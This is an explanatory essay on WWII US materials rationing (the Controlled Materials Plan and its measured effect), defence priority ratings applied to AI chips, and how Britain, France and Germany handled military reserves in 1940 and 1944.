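The Board first replaced the ratings with the Production Requirements Plan, which became compulsory in the summer of 1942. Each factory reported its orders, stocks and the materials it needed. The Board added up the requests and told each factory how much of each metal it could buy. The Board could then avoid sending steel to a factory that had too little copper to use it. It also meant to hold back a considerable "kitty" of materials for emergencies and mistakes.

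This required officials in Washington to make decisions for thousands of factories. Critics objected that a company making valves seldom knew which weapons its valves would go into, so it couldn't fill in the forms properly. Even a company that made a vital part for a bombsight might have to shut down if the Board lost the company's form. Time magazine reported that the plan's own paperwork had made it unworkable.

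Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who joined the War Production Board in September 1942, produced a simpler scheme in six weeks. The Board announced it on 2 November as the Controlled Materials Plan. It covered only certain forms and shapes of carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminium (War Production Board, *Controlled Materials Plan*, 1942). Eberstadt expected that controlling these few metals would limit demand across the rest of the war economy, because a factory with less steel would need fewer workers and less of everything else.

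The plan gave most of the detailed decisions to "claimant agencies", such as the Army, the Navy and the office that supplied the Allies. There were seven at first and 14 by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). In the landing-craft example, the plan would work like this:

1. The Navy asks for 150 tons of steel for the next quarter.
2. The Board compares all the agencies' requests with the steel it expects mills to produce, and allots the Navy 100 tons.
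3. The Navy cuts its programme from 50 landing craft to 33 and gives its shipbuilder an allotment of 99 tons.
4. The shipbuilder passes 33 tons of the allotment to each of the three parts makers.
5. Each parts maker sends its allotment number to a mill with its order, and the mill reports what it ships.

The allotment number worked like a ration ticket. A company that cheated risked a $10,000 fine, and the people responsible risked a year in prison. Manufacturers of goods with many buyers, such as standard hardware, could get their allotments directly from the Board, because tracing every order to one agency would have been impractical.

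The plan didn't start until April 1943 and wasn't compulsory until July. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that Eberstadt's files on the plan are almost entirely about staffing. Few people had experience of controlling materials, and it was hard to find any who would move to Washington full-time, so the Board had to build up its review capacity before it could ration steel.

### What agencies asked for and what they used

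These are the figures for the last quarter of 1943, from Landon-Lane and Rockoff.

| Material | Agencies asked for | Expected supply | Board allotted | Agencies passed on to main contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Alloy steel (million short tons) | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Copper (million pounds) | 450 | 345 | 364 | 331 |
| Aluminium (million pounds) | 803 | 782 | 728 | 686 |

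Agencies still exaggerated, but now they inflated quantities instead of ratings. The office that allocated aluminium for aircraft kept what *Wartime Production Controls* (1949), by Novick, Anshen and Truppner, calls a "double set of books". Landon-Lane and Rockoff take this to mean that the office overstated its needs to get a larger allotment. Its reported figures took two quarters to match its actual use. The Board had staff who checked whether agencies needed the quantities they requested, and whether they needed them that soon. An allotment system still needs such checks, because an agency that doubles its request may get more than an honest one.

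That quarter, the Board promised about 9% more carbon steel than it expected mills to produce, possibly to press them to produce as much as they could. If agencies and contractors left 8% of their allotments unused, they would use about 100 of every 109 tons promised, roughly what the Board expected mills to produce. By contrast, the Board left about 7% of the expected aluminium unallotted, though it's not clear whether it meant this as a reserve.

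Agencies and contractors probably held much of the reserve, and some of them kept materials back for emergencies. As with vaccine doses, a single shared reserve could probably have been smaller.

### Parts that the plan didn't cover

The plan rationed metal, but companies still bought parts such as valves, motors and bearings under the old ratings. A manufacturer with too many orders carrying the same top rating had to fill them in the sequence they arrived. The Navy could therefore receive electrical equipment for ships that were a year from launch while the Army waited for something it needed urgently.

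Allotting steel doesn't help if the factory that turns it into pumps is the bottleneck. Escort ships, aviation fuel and synthetic rubber all needed some of the same scarce parts in the winter of 1942–43. Time reported that the head of the rubber programme got 43.6% of what he wanted after a bitter dispute.

The Board dealt with this by scheduling some parts directly. Under an order of February 1943, makers of the less critical parts had to report their capacity and orders. Makers of more critical parts could deliver only on a schedule the Board approved. For the scarcest parts, a customer needed the Board's permission even to place an order, and the Board could choose the factory. Scheduling parts took much more work per item than rationing three metals, so it made sense only for parts that were holding up something important.

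### How much the plan contributed

American munitions production rose from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943, at 1943 costs. In an influential 1951 history, Eliot Janeway credited the Controlled Materials Plan with this increase, and many later historians agreed. The plan began in 1943, so comparing annual totals makes this explanation look plausible.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff looked at the monthly figures instead. By July 1943, when the plan became compulsory, munitions production had already reached 86% of its wartime peak. Their tests for changes in the growth rate found that growth sped up in most kinds of munitions in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in most of them in late 1943 or 1944. Only ammunition sped up again in between, in February 1943, before the plan started.

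Landon-Lane and Rockoff think it unlikely that companies changed their behaviour as soon as the Board announced the plan in November 1942, because few people believed the Board's promises by then. A company that did expect strict rationing would also have had a reason to hoard steel while it could.

Metal had become easier to get by the time the rationing began. Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October and steel in March 1944. Production then fell because customers ordered less, not because mills lacked capacity. The unused allotments also suggest that metal was easier to get, since few companies short of steel would have left their allotments unused.

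The plan could still have helped factories do more with the same metal. In the US Maritime Commission's shipyards, output per hour of labour rose about 12% between July 1943 and its first peak a few months later. The plan can't have added more than that, and it probably added much less, because yards that build the same ship repeatedly get faster anyway. Steel stocks in the yards fell to their lowest level in August 1943, possibly because of the plan, but they had been falling since May and soon rose again.

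Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the surge in output to a gold rush. The government offered generous prices and paid for new factories, so companies and workers rushed into war production, and output rose once the factories were ready. The Army's cuts in late 1942 probably helped too. *Full Tide of War* argues that no system of control could have worked without cuts to the programmes, because the total load was too heavy.

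This is strong evidence against the claim that the plan caused the surge. It is weaker evidence on whether the old ratings could have kept production so high through late 1943, because that was never tried. Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that a factory can normally sustain a high rate of output once it has reached it, as long as orders continue. But factories had stopped for lack of materials in 1942, and the Board's scheduling of scarce parts may have prevented more stoppages. In their statistical test, the plan's estimated effect was positive for every kind of munitions except aircraft, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

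The plan would probably have helped more a year earlier, when shortages were closing production lines. *Industrial Mobilization* notes that the US government took from August 1939 to May 1943 to set up its mobilisation agencies, and argues that output could have been even higher.

### American defence ratings today

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president give defence orders priority, and the Commerce Department's rules under it use just two grades, DX and DO. Suppliers must put DX orders ahead of DO orders, and both ahead of ordinary orders. DX is for programmes of the highest national importance, and military programmes need approval from the secretary or deputy secretary of defense to use it. These limits make the top grade much harder to overuse than it was in 1942, when thousands of officials and contractors could use it.

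Companies still pass ratings on to their suppliers, as they did in the war, but the rules forbid them from using a rating to get more than they need or to get it sooner than they need it. If two orders with the same rating conflict, the supplier first fills the one the customer needs earlier. If both are needed on the same date, it first fills the one it received earlier. Ranking orders by required delivery date would have helped the Army when it was waiting behind the Navy's unfinished ships.

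If the government rated orders for AI chips this way, the ratings would work well as long as rated orders were a small part of the total. Suppose a chip maker can deliver 100,000 chips a month. If rated orders came to 20,000, those buyers would get all their chips on time. But if every large AI company did defence work and rated orders reached 150,000, the ratings wouldn't determine which buyers should get fewer chips than they ordered. The government would then have to set each buyer's quantity, which the Act also allows. The "strategic compute" that OpenAI has asked Congress for is closer to an allotment than to a rating, because it would be a dedicated supply.

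A rating on chips alone could also repeat the problem of the landing craft. A data centre needs electricity, transformers and cooling equipment as well as chips, so a buyer with top priority for chips might have to store them until the transformers arrived.

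## Military reserves in 1940 and 1944

A planner in 1943 could correct a bad steel allotment with the next quarter's supply, but a general who sends his last fresh troops to the wrong place may have nothing left to correct the mistake with. Britain, France and Germany each had to decide during the Second World War how much to hold in reserve, and some older theory makes their choices easier to compare.

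### Why Clausewitz distrusted strategic reserves

In *On War*, the Prussian general Clausewitz wrote that a reserve has two possible purposes, to renew a fight already under way and to deal with surprises. He thought a commander needed a reserve within a battle but was suspicious of keeping troops out of the battle that would decide the war.

Clausewitz argues for keeping a reserve within a battle because fighting wears troops out. Suppose each side has 1,000 men, and one side sends all of them to fight while the other sends 500 and keeps 500 out of range. The 1,000 fire twice as many shots, but they stand closer together and are easier to hit, so each side might lose 200. Both sides then have 800 men, but on one side all 800 are tired, disorganised and short of ammunition, while on the other 500 are fresh. Clausewitz admits that the side with the reserve would probably do somewhat worse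 than this at first and might have to give ground, but he thinks nearly every experienced officer would still prefer to have the fresh troops. They have to arrive while the enemy is still in disorder, because a reserve that arrives the next day can't rescue a beaten army.

In his view, a whole campaign is different because troops who are present but don't fight stay fit for the next task, and their presence can help win with fewer losses. Nobody can calculate how many men a campaign will need, so a commander should use all available troops at once.

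He allows for a strategic reserve only to the extent that the enemy's plans are uncertain, and he thinks large plans are hard to hide. An enemy can conceal where it will cross a river until shortly beforehand, but newspapers usually report the route of an invasion before the first shot. He calls keeping troops for use after the decisive battle "opposed to common sense". Prussia did this in 1806, when it left 20,000 men too far away to reach the river Saale in time, where Napoleon beat its main army. It kept another 25,000 further east and planned to mobilise them only later.

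Events in the Second World War count against the claim that large plans are hard to conceal. France misjudged the main German attack in 1940, and Germany misjudged the Allied landing in 1944. Clausewitz's advice is also hard to follow when allies disagree about which battle is decisive.

### British fighters for France

In 1940, Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding led Fighter Command, the part of the Royal Air Force that defended Britain against air attack. The Air Staff had estimated that he needed 52 squadrons. In his official despatch, printed in The London Gazette (1946), he says he had the equivalent of 34 when war began. He asked for 12 more, and the Air Ministry at first offered two but soon agreed to more. HyperWar's *Norway to Dunkirk*, a chapter of the official history of Britain's home defence, reports 57 fighter squadrons by the spring of 1940, six of them in France.

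Germany attacked France and the Low Countries on 10 May. Over the next ten days, the British government changed its mind several times about sending more fighters.

| Date in May 1940 | Decision | Squadrons sent |
|---|---|---|
| 10–11 | The Air Ministry sends the reinforcements that Britain had promised | 4 |
| 13 | It sends 32 more Hurricane fighters | About 2 |
| 15 | The War Cabinet hears Dowding and refuses a French request for ten squadrons | 0 |
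| 16, early | The War Cabinet sends eight half-squadrons | Equivalent of 4 |
| 16, late | It agrees that six squadrons based in Kent will take turns to fight from French airfields | 6, for half of each day |
| 19–20 | Churchill, then the War Cabinet, rules that no more will leave | 0 |

The French prime minister, Paul Reynaud, had asked for the ten squadrons on 14 May, the day after German troops crossed the river Meuse. He said the battle might decide the whole war. France needed a counter-attack to close the gap, and its own air force was too weak to support one. German bombers were also hitting the railways that French reinforcements needed, according to *Collapse in the West*, a chapter of the RAF's official history.

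Britain had a selfish reason to agree. The estimate of 52 squadrons assumed that bombers would come from the east, but if France fell, they could also come from the French coast. A squadron that helped save France would therefore be defending Britain too.

Dowding replied that his fighters were worth less in France. At home, radar guided them to the enemy. The few radar stations in northern France worked poorly over land, and the warning system there still depended on observers. In a letter to the Air Ministry on 16 May, the day after his Cabinet hearing, he reported that he was down to the equivalent of 36 squadrons (Dowding, 1940, *Sir Hugh Dowding's 10 Point Memorandum*). He warned that sending more fighters to France would increase losses, which would lead to more requests for reinforcements. He wanted the ministry to decide the smallest force to keep at home and refuse to go below it,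 however urgent the appeals. If Britain used up its fighters in France, he wrote, defeat there would mean "the final, complete and irremediable defeat of this country".

Reynaud and Dowding both wanted to concentrate on the decisive battle, as Clausewitz advised, but Dowding expected to fight it over England. Some made-up probabilities show what they would have had to agree on. Suppose France has a 10% chance of holding out without the ten squadrons, and Britain has a 70% chance of surviving alone if France falls. Assuming Britain is safe if France holds, its overall chance is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7, or 73%. If sending the squadrons would cut Britain's chance of surviving alone to 50%, it would have to raise France's chance above 46% to be worthwhile. If it would cut Britain's chance only to 65%, raising France's to 23% would be enough.

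There were good reasons in May 1940 to doubt that ten squadrons could do that much. The British government thought no counter-attack was possible for several days, and fighters alone couldn't have made one succeed. The remaining airfields in northern France could take only three more squadrons at a time. Cyril Newall, the head of the RAF, reported this limit to the War Cabinet on 16 May. It led to the arrangement in Kent, in which three squadrons flew to France each morning and the other three replaced them at midday.

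The arrangement was also partly reversible, because the squadrons kept their English bases and the government could stop the flights the next day. Sending half-squadrons was a worse compromise. The Air Ministry thought that losing eight halves would hurt Dowding less than losing four whole squadrons, because he could rebuild around the halves that stayed. The London Gazette records his reply that he had neither the time nor the staff. He had to merge the remaining halves, which made them less efficient.

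Of the 261 Hurricanes that fought with the air force supporting the British army in France, 66 came home. The enemy destroyed 75, and the RAF left behind another 120 damaged ones that it couldn't repair in time. A safe base and a few more days might have saved those 120, which were about 60% of the 195 lost. *Collapse in the West* puts the loss at about a quarter of Britain's modern fighters.

Dowding's despatch gives a higher figure, probably because it includes other units. It reports 250 Hurricanes lost between 8 and 18 May, or about 23 a day. British factories were making about two a day when war began, and even if they had tripled their output by May, losses would have been almost four times production.

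Accounts differ on how much Dowding's appearance before the War Cabinet achieved. Dowding wrote in his despatch that his arguments prevailed and that Britain sent no more fighters except to cover the final evacuation. Both official histories show that the Cabinet's refusal to send more lasted less than a day. His letter of 16 May supports them, since he would have had little reason to write it if the Cabinet had settled the matter on the 15th. The lasting decision came on 19 May, after Churchill and the Air Staff had considered the letter and the French position had become much worse. Either or both may have influenced Churchill.

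### The missing French reserve

On 16 May 1940, Churchill flew to Paris and asked General Maurice Gamelin, the Allied commander, where his strategic reserve was. Gamelin answered "Aucune" ("None"), according to WW2 Today's *Destination Dunkirk*, which draws on Churchill's account.

France had held such a force eight months earlier. Under Gamelin's first plan, drawn up in September 1939, much of the Seventh Army waited in reserve near Reims. *Trying Not to Lose It* (Shuster, 2023) describes how Gamelin gave up this reserve in two steps. In November, he moved the proposed defensive line 65–95 kilometres further east, to the river Dyle in Belgium, and assigned the Seventh Army to its northern end. In March 1940, he extended the plan so that the army would advance to Breda, in the Netherlands.

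Gamelin worried that Germany had more divisions than France. He hoped that advancing would add the Belgian and Dutch armies to his own and keep the fighting away from France's northern factories. Britain liked the plan because it wanted to keep German aircraft and submarines away from the nearby coast. Gamelin was using his reserve to gain a larger force, the Dutch army of about ten divisions, but the Dutch had refused to plan with the Allies beforehand. General Alphonse Georges, who commanded the front, and General Henri Giraud, who led the Seventh Army, distrusted the idea.

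The trade failed within a week. The Seventh Army reached the Netherlands but was retreating by 13 May, and the Dutch army surrendered on 15 May. Meanwhile, the main German force came through the Ardennes, a hilly forest much further south, and crossed the Meuse at Sedan and near Dinant. Sedan is about 80 kilometres from Reims and about 210 from Breda in a straight line.

Transport was a problem as well as distance. The French had given the Seventh Army extra motor transport for its long advance, which left the armies behind the Meuse short. When Germany broke through, the few remaining reserves were poorly equipped, and troops from the fortified Maginot Line had to travel on railways that German aircraft were bombing. The Seventh Army was one of the few forces that could have moved quickly by road. France also had three heavy armoured divisions, but its commanders sent them into battle separately,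 and the divisions soon lost most of their value as a reserve.

The French staff had thought they could manage without a large reserve near the Ardennes because they expected a dangerous German build-up there to take 15 days and aircraft to spot it. German troops crossed the Meuse on the fourth day of the campaign.

Gamelin had once expected something close to the real attack. In October 1939, he told General Edmund Ironside, the head of the British army, that he expected Germany to advance through Luxembourg and the Ardennes and then cross the Meuse. *Conduct and Consequences of the Campaign*, from the official history of the British army in France, cites Ironside's report of this. Gamelin later decided that a large attack there was impracticable. Even without knowing which opinion was right, he had reason to keep mobile troops between the two routes.

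Historians disagree about the rest of his plan. Shuster thinks that all three versions were flawed and that the Allies advanced into a trap. The official history found no German document that described a trap, and it defends the advance to the Dyle. It argues that without Allied help, Belgium would have seen no point in resisting, and the northern German armies could have reached the French frontier in days instead of more than two weeks. But it agrees that sending the Seventh Army into the Netherlands wasted a valuable reserve.

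A reserve at Reims might still have failed, because the French command was slow to use the forces it had. On 18 May, Georges was planning a counter-attack from north and south. Gamelin suggested one on the 19th, and his successor, General Maxime Weygand, discussed it on the 21st. They set it for the 26th, but by the 25th nobody had coordinated the northern and southern attacks, and the operation never took place. A reserve that close to Sedan would have helped only if someone had ordered it forward within a day or two.

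### German armour in Normandy

In 1944, Germany was the defender. It expected the Allies to land in northern France but didn't know where, and its generals disagreed about where to station the tank divisions.

Field Marshal Erwin Rommel, who commanded the armies on the northern coast, wanted the reserves close to the beaches. He had fought under Allied air attack in North Africa and believed long columns of tanks couldn't move by day. He also thought Germany had to defeat the landing within the first day or two, before the Allies brought ashore more troops than Germany could match.

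General Leo Geyr von Schweppenburg, who commanded the armoured forces in the west, wanted to mass them inland around Paris. He thought tanks spread along hundreds of kilometres of coast would be weak everywhere, and most would be far from the landing. Allied warships had broken up German armoured attacks near the beaches in Sicily and Italy, so he preferred to fight beyond the range of their guns. Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, the commander in the west, largely agreed with him.

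A simplified example shows why the argument depended on air power. Germany has four tank divisions, and the Allies may land at either of two places. To win, Germany must get at least three divisions to the right place within two days. Divisions in the centre take a day and a half to arrive, or three days under air attack. Moving from one landing place to the other takes twice as long as moving from the centre.

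| Where the divisions wait | Arrived within two days, no air attack | Arrived within two days, under air attack |
|---|---|---|
| All four in the centre | 4 | 0 |
| Two at each landing place | 2 | 2 |
| All four at one landing place | 4 or 0 | 4 or 0 |
| One at each place, two in the centre | 3 | 1 |

Without air attack, Geyr's plan always works. Under air attack, Germany can win only by putting its whole force in one place and guessing correctly. Splitting the force evenly along the coast fails with or without air attack. If the divisions in the centre have to wait three-quarters of a day for permission to move, they arrive after two and a quarter days, which is too late even without air attack.

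Hitler imposed a compromise in the spring of 1944. Rommel got three of the ten armoured and motorised divisions in the west, and the command in southern France got another three. The other four became a reserve that only the high command, in practice Hitler, could release.

The Allies landed in Normandy early on 6 June. Before dawn, Rundstedt ordered two of the reserve divisions, the 12th SS Panzer and Panzer Lehr, towards the coast and asked the high command for approval. It stopped them and didn't release them until the afternoon. The first units of the 12th SS went into action on 7 June, and Panzer Lehr joined the front over the next two days.

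Alfred Jodl, the high command's operations chief, withheld the divisions because he thought the landing might be a diversion. The usual account instead blames this delay on staff who were afraid to wake Hitler, but he might well have refused too if someone had woken him. For weeks afterwards he expected a second, larger landing near Calais, as an Allied deception plan had encouraged him to do.

Events didn't fully support either general. Geyr had wanted the inland divisions to attack together, but air attacks slowed them and they joined the fighting one at a time. On 10 June, while he was preparing a larger attack, Allied aircraft bombed his headquarters, wounding him and killing much of his staff. Rommel did have one armoured division near the beaches, the 21st Panzer, but it didn't stop the landing either. Rommel was on leave in Germany on the morning of the landing. The division first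 moved against British paratroopers, was then ordered to turn round, and attacked towards the coast only in the late afternoon. A few of its troops reached the sea but withdrew that night.

The harm the aircraft did on the roads is hard to measure exactly. Panzer Lehr's commander, Fritz Bayerlein, later claimed to have lost well over 200 vehicles on the way to the front. The historian Niklas Zetterling checked this against the division's own records and argued that the real losses were much smaller. Much of the familiar account comes from German generals writing after the war, when they had good reason to blame Hitler and Allied aircraft. Even if Zetterling is right, fear of air attack made columns travel at night, scatter and hide, so they could arrive late without losing many tanks.

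### Judging the decisions by what was known

| | British fighters, 1940 | French Seventh Army, 1940 | German reserve divisions, 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to move | Hours to fly, longer to set up a base | Days | One to three days |
| Who could release it | The War Cabinet | Gamelin, who committed it in advance | Hitler |
| Whether the country could replace it | Partly, within weeks | Not during the campaign | Only slowly |
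| When the main threat became clear | In July, when large attacks on Britain began | Within about four days | Weeks after the landing |

A reserve is useful only if it arrives before the enemy has secured its objective. In that time, somebody has to recognise the main attack, get permission to respond and move the troops. Rommel wanted to shorten the move, but that required guessing where the attack would come. Letting a local commander release the reserve shortens the wait for permission without requiring that guess, though a commander who can act quickly can also send it to meet a diversion. An AI testing institute also has to decide who can reassign its testers. If only the director can take them off a scheduled review, an incident on a Friday evening may have to wait until Monday.

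A fighter kept on the ground today can still be used tomorrow, whereas an unused review-day is lost. A fighter abandoned in France is also lost, which is a reason to hold back more fighters, especially when factories can't replace losses as fast as they occur.

Britain's victory in the air battle that followed doesn't prove Dowding was right, because Britain might have won with fewer squadrons. By 10 July, the date he chose for the start of the battle, he had 59, although many were new or still recovering. Aircraft production had improved so much under a new minister, Lord Beaverbrook, that trained pilots were becoming harder to replace than aircraft. The British had also overestimated the German air force, believing it had more than 5,000 front-line aircraft, not counting transports, including over 2,000 bombers. It actually had about 1,500 to 1,700 bombers and 1,200 fighters in the west.

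On 16 May, Dowding couldn't count on having seven weeks to recover, and nobody in London knew that Germany had approved no plan to cross the Channel. He did know that his force was 16 squadrons below the official minimum and was losing aircraft much faster than it could replace them. His decision was sound on that evidence, and would have been even if Britain had later lost.

Gamelin's decision looks poor even without hindsight. He had considered an attack through the Ardennes, and his generals had doubts about the advance to Breda. He also committed his most mobile reserve two months before the attack, to help the Netherlands, which wouldn't plan with him. If Germany had attacked mainly through central Belgium, as he expected, the Seventh Army might have been useful in the north, but France would still have had little left for a surprise elsewhere.

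The German high command had a better excuse for hesitating on 6 June, because a second landing was a real possibility and moving the reserve too early could have left Calais exposed. Its mistake was to decide in the spring that a reserve that had to move within hours would need approval from a distant headquarters. It could have decided then how many divisions Rundstedt could move on his own authority and kept the rest for Calais.
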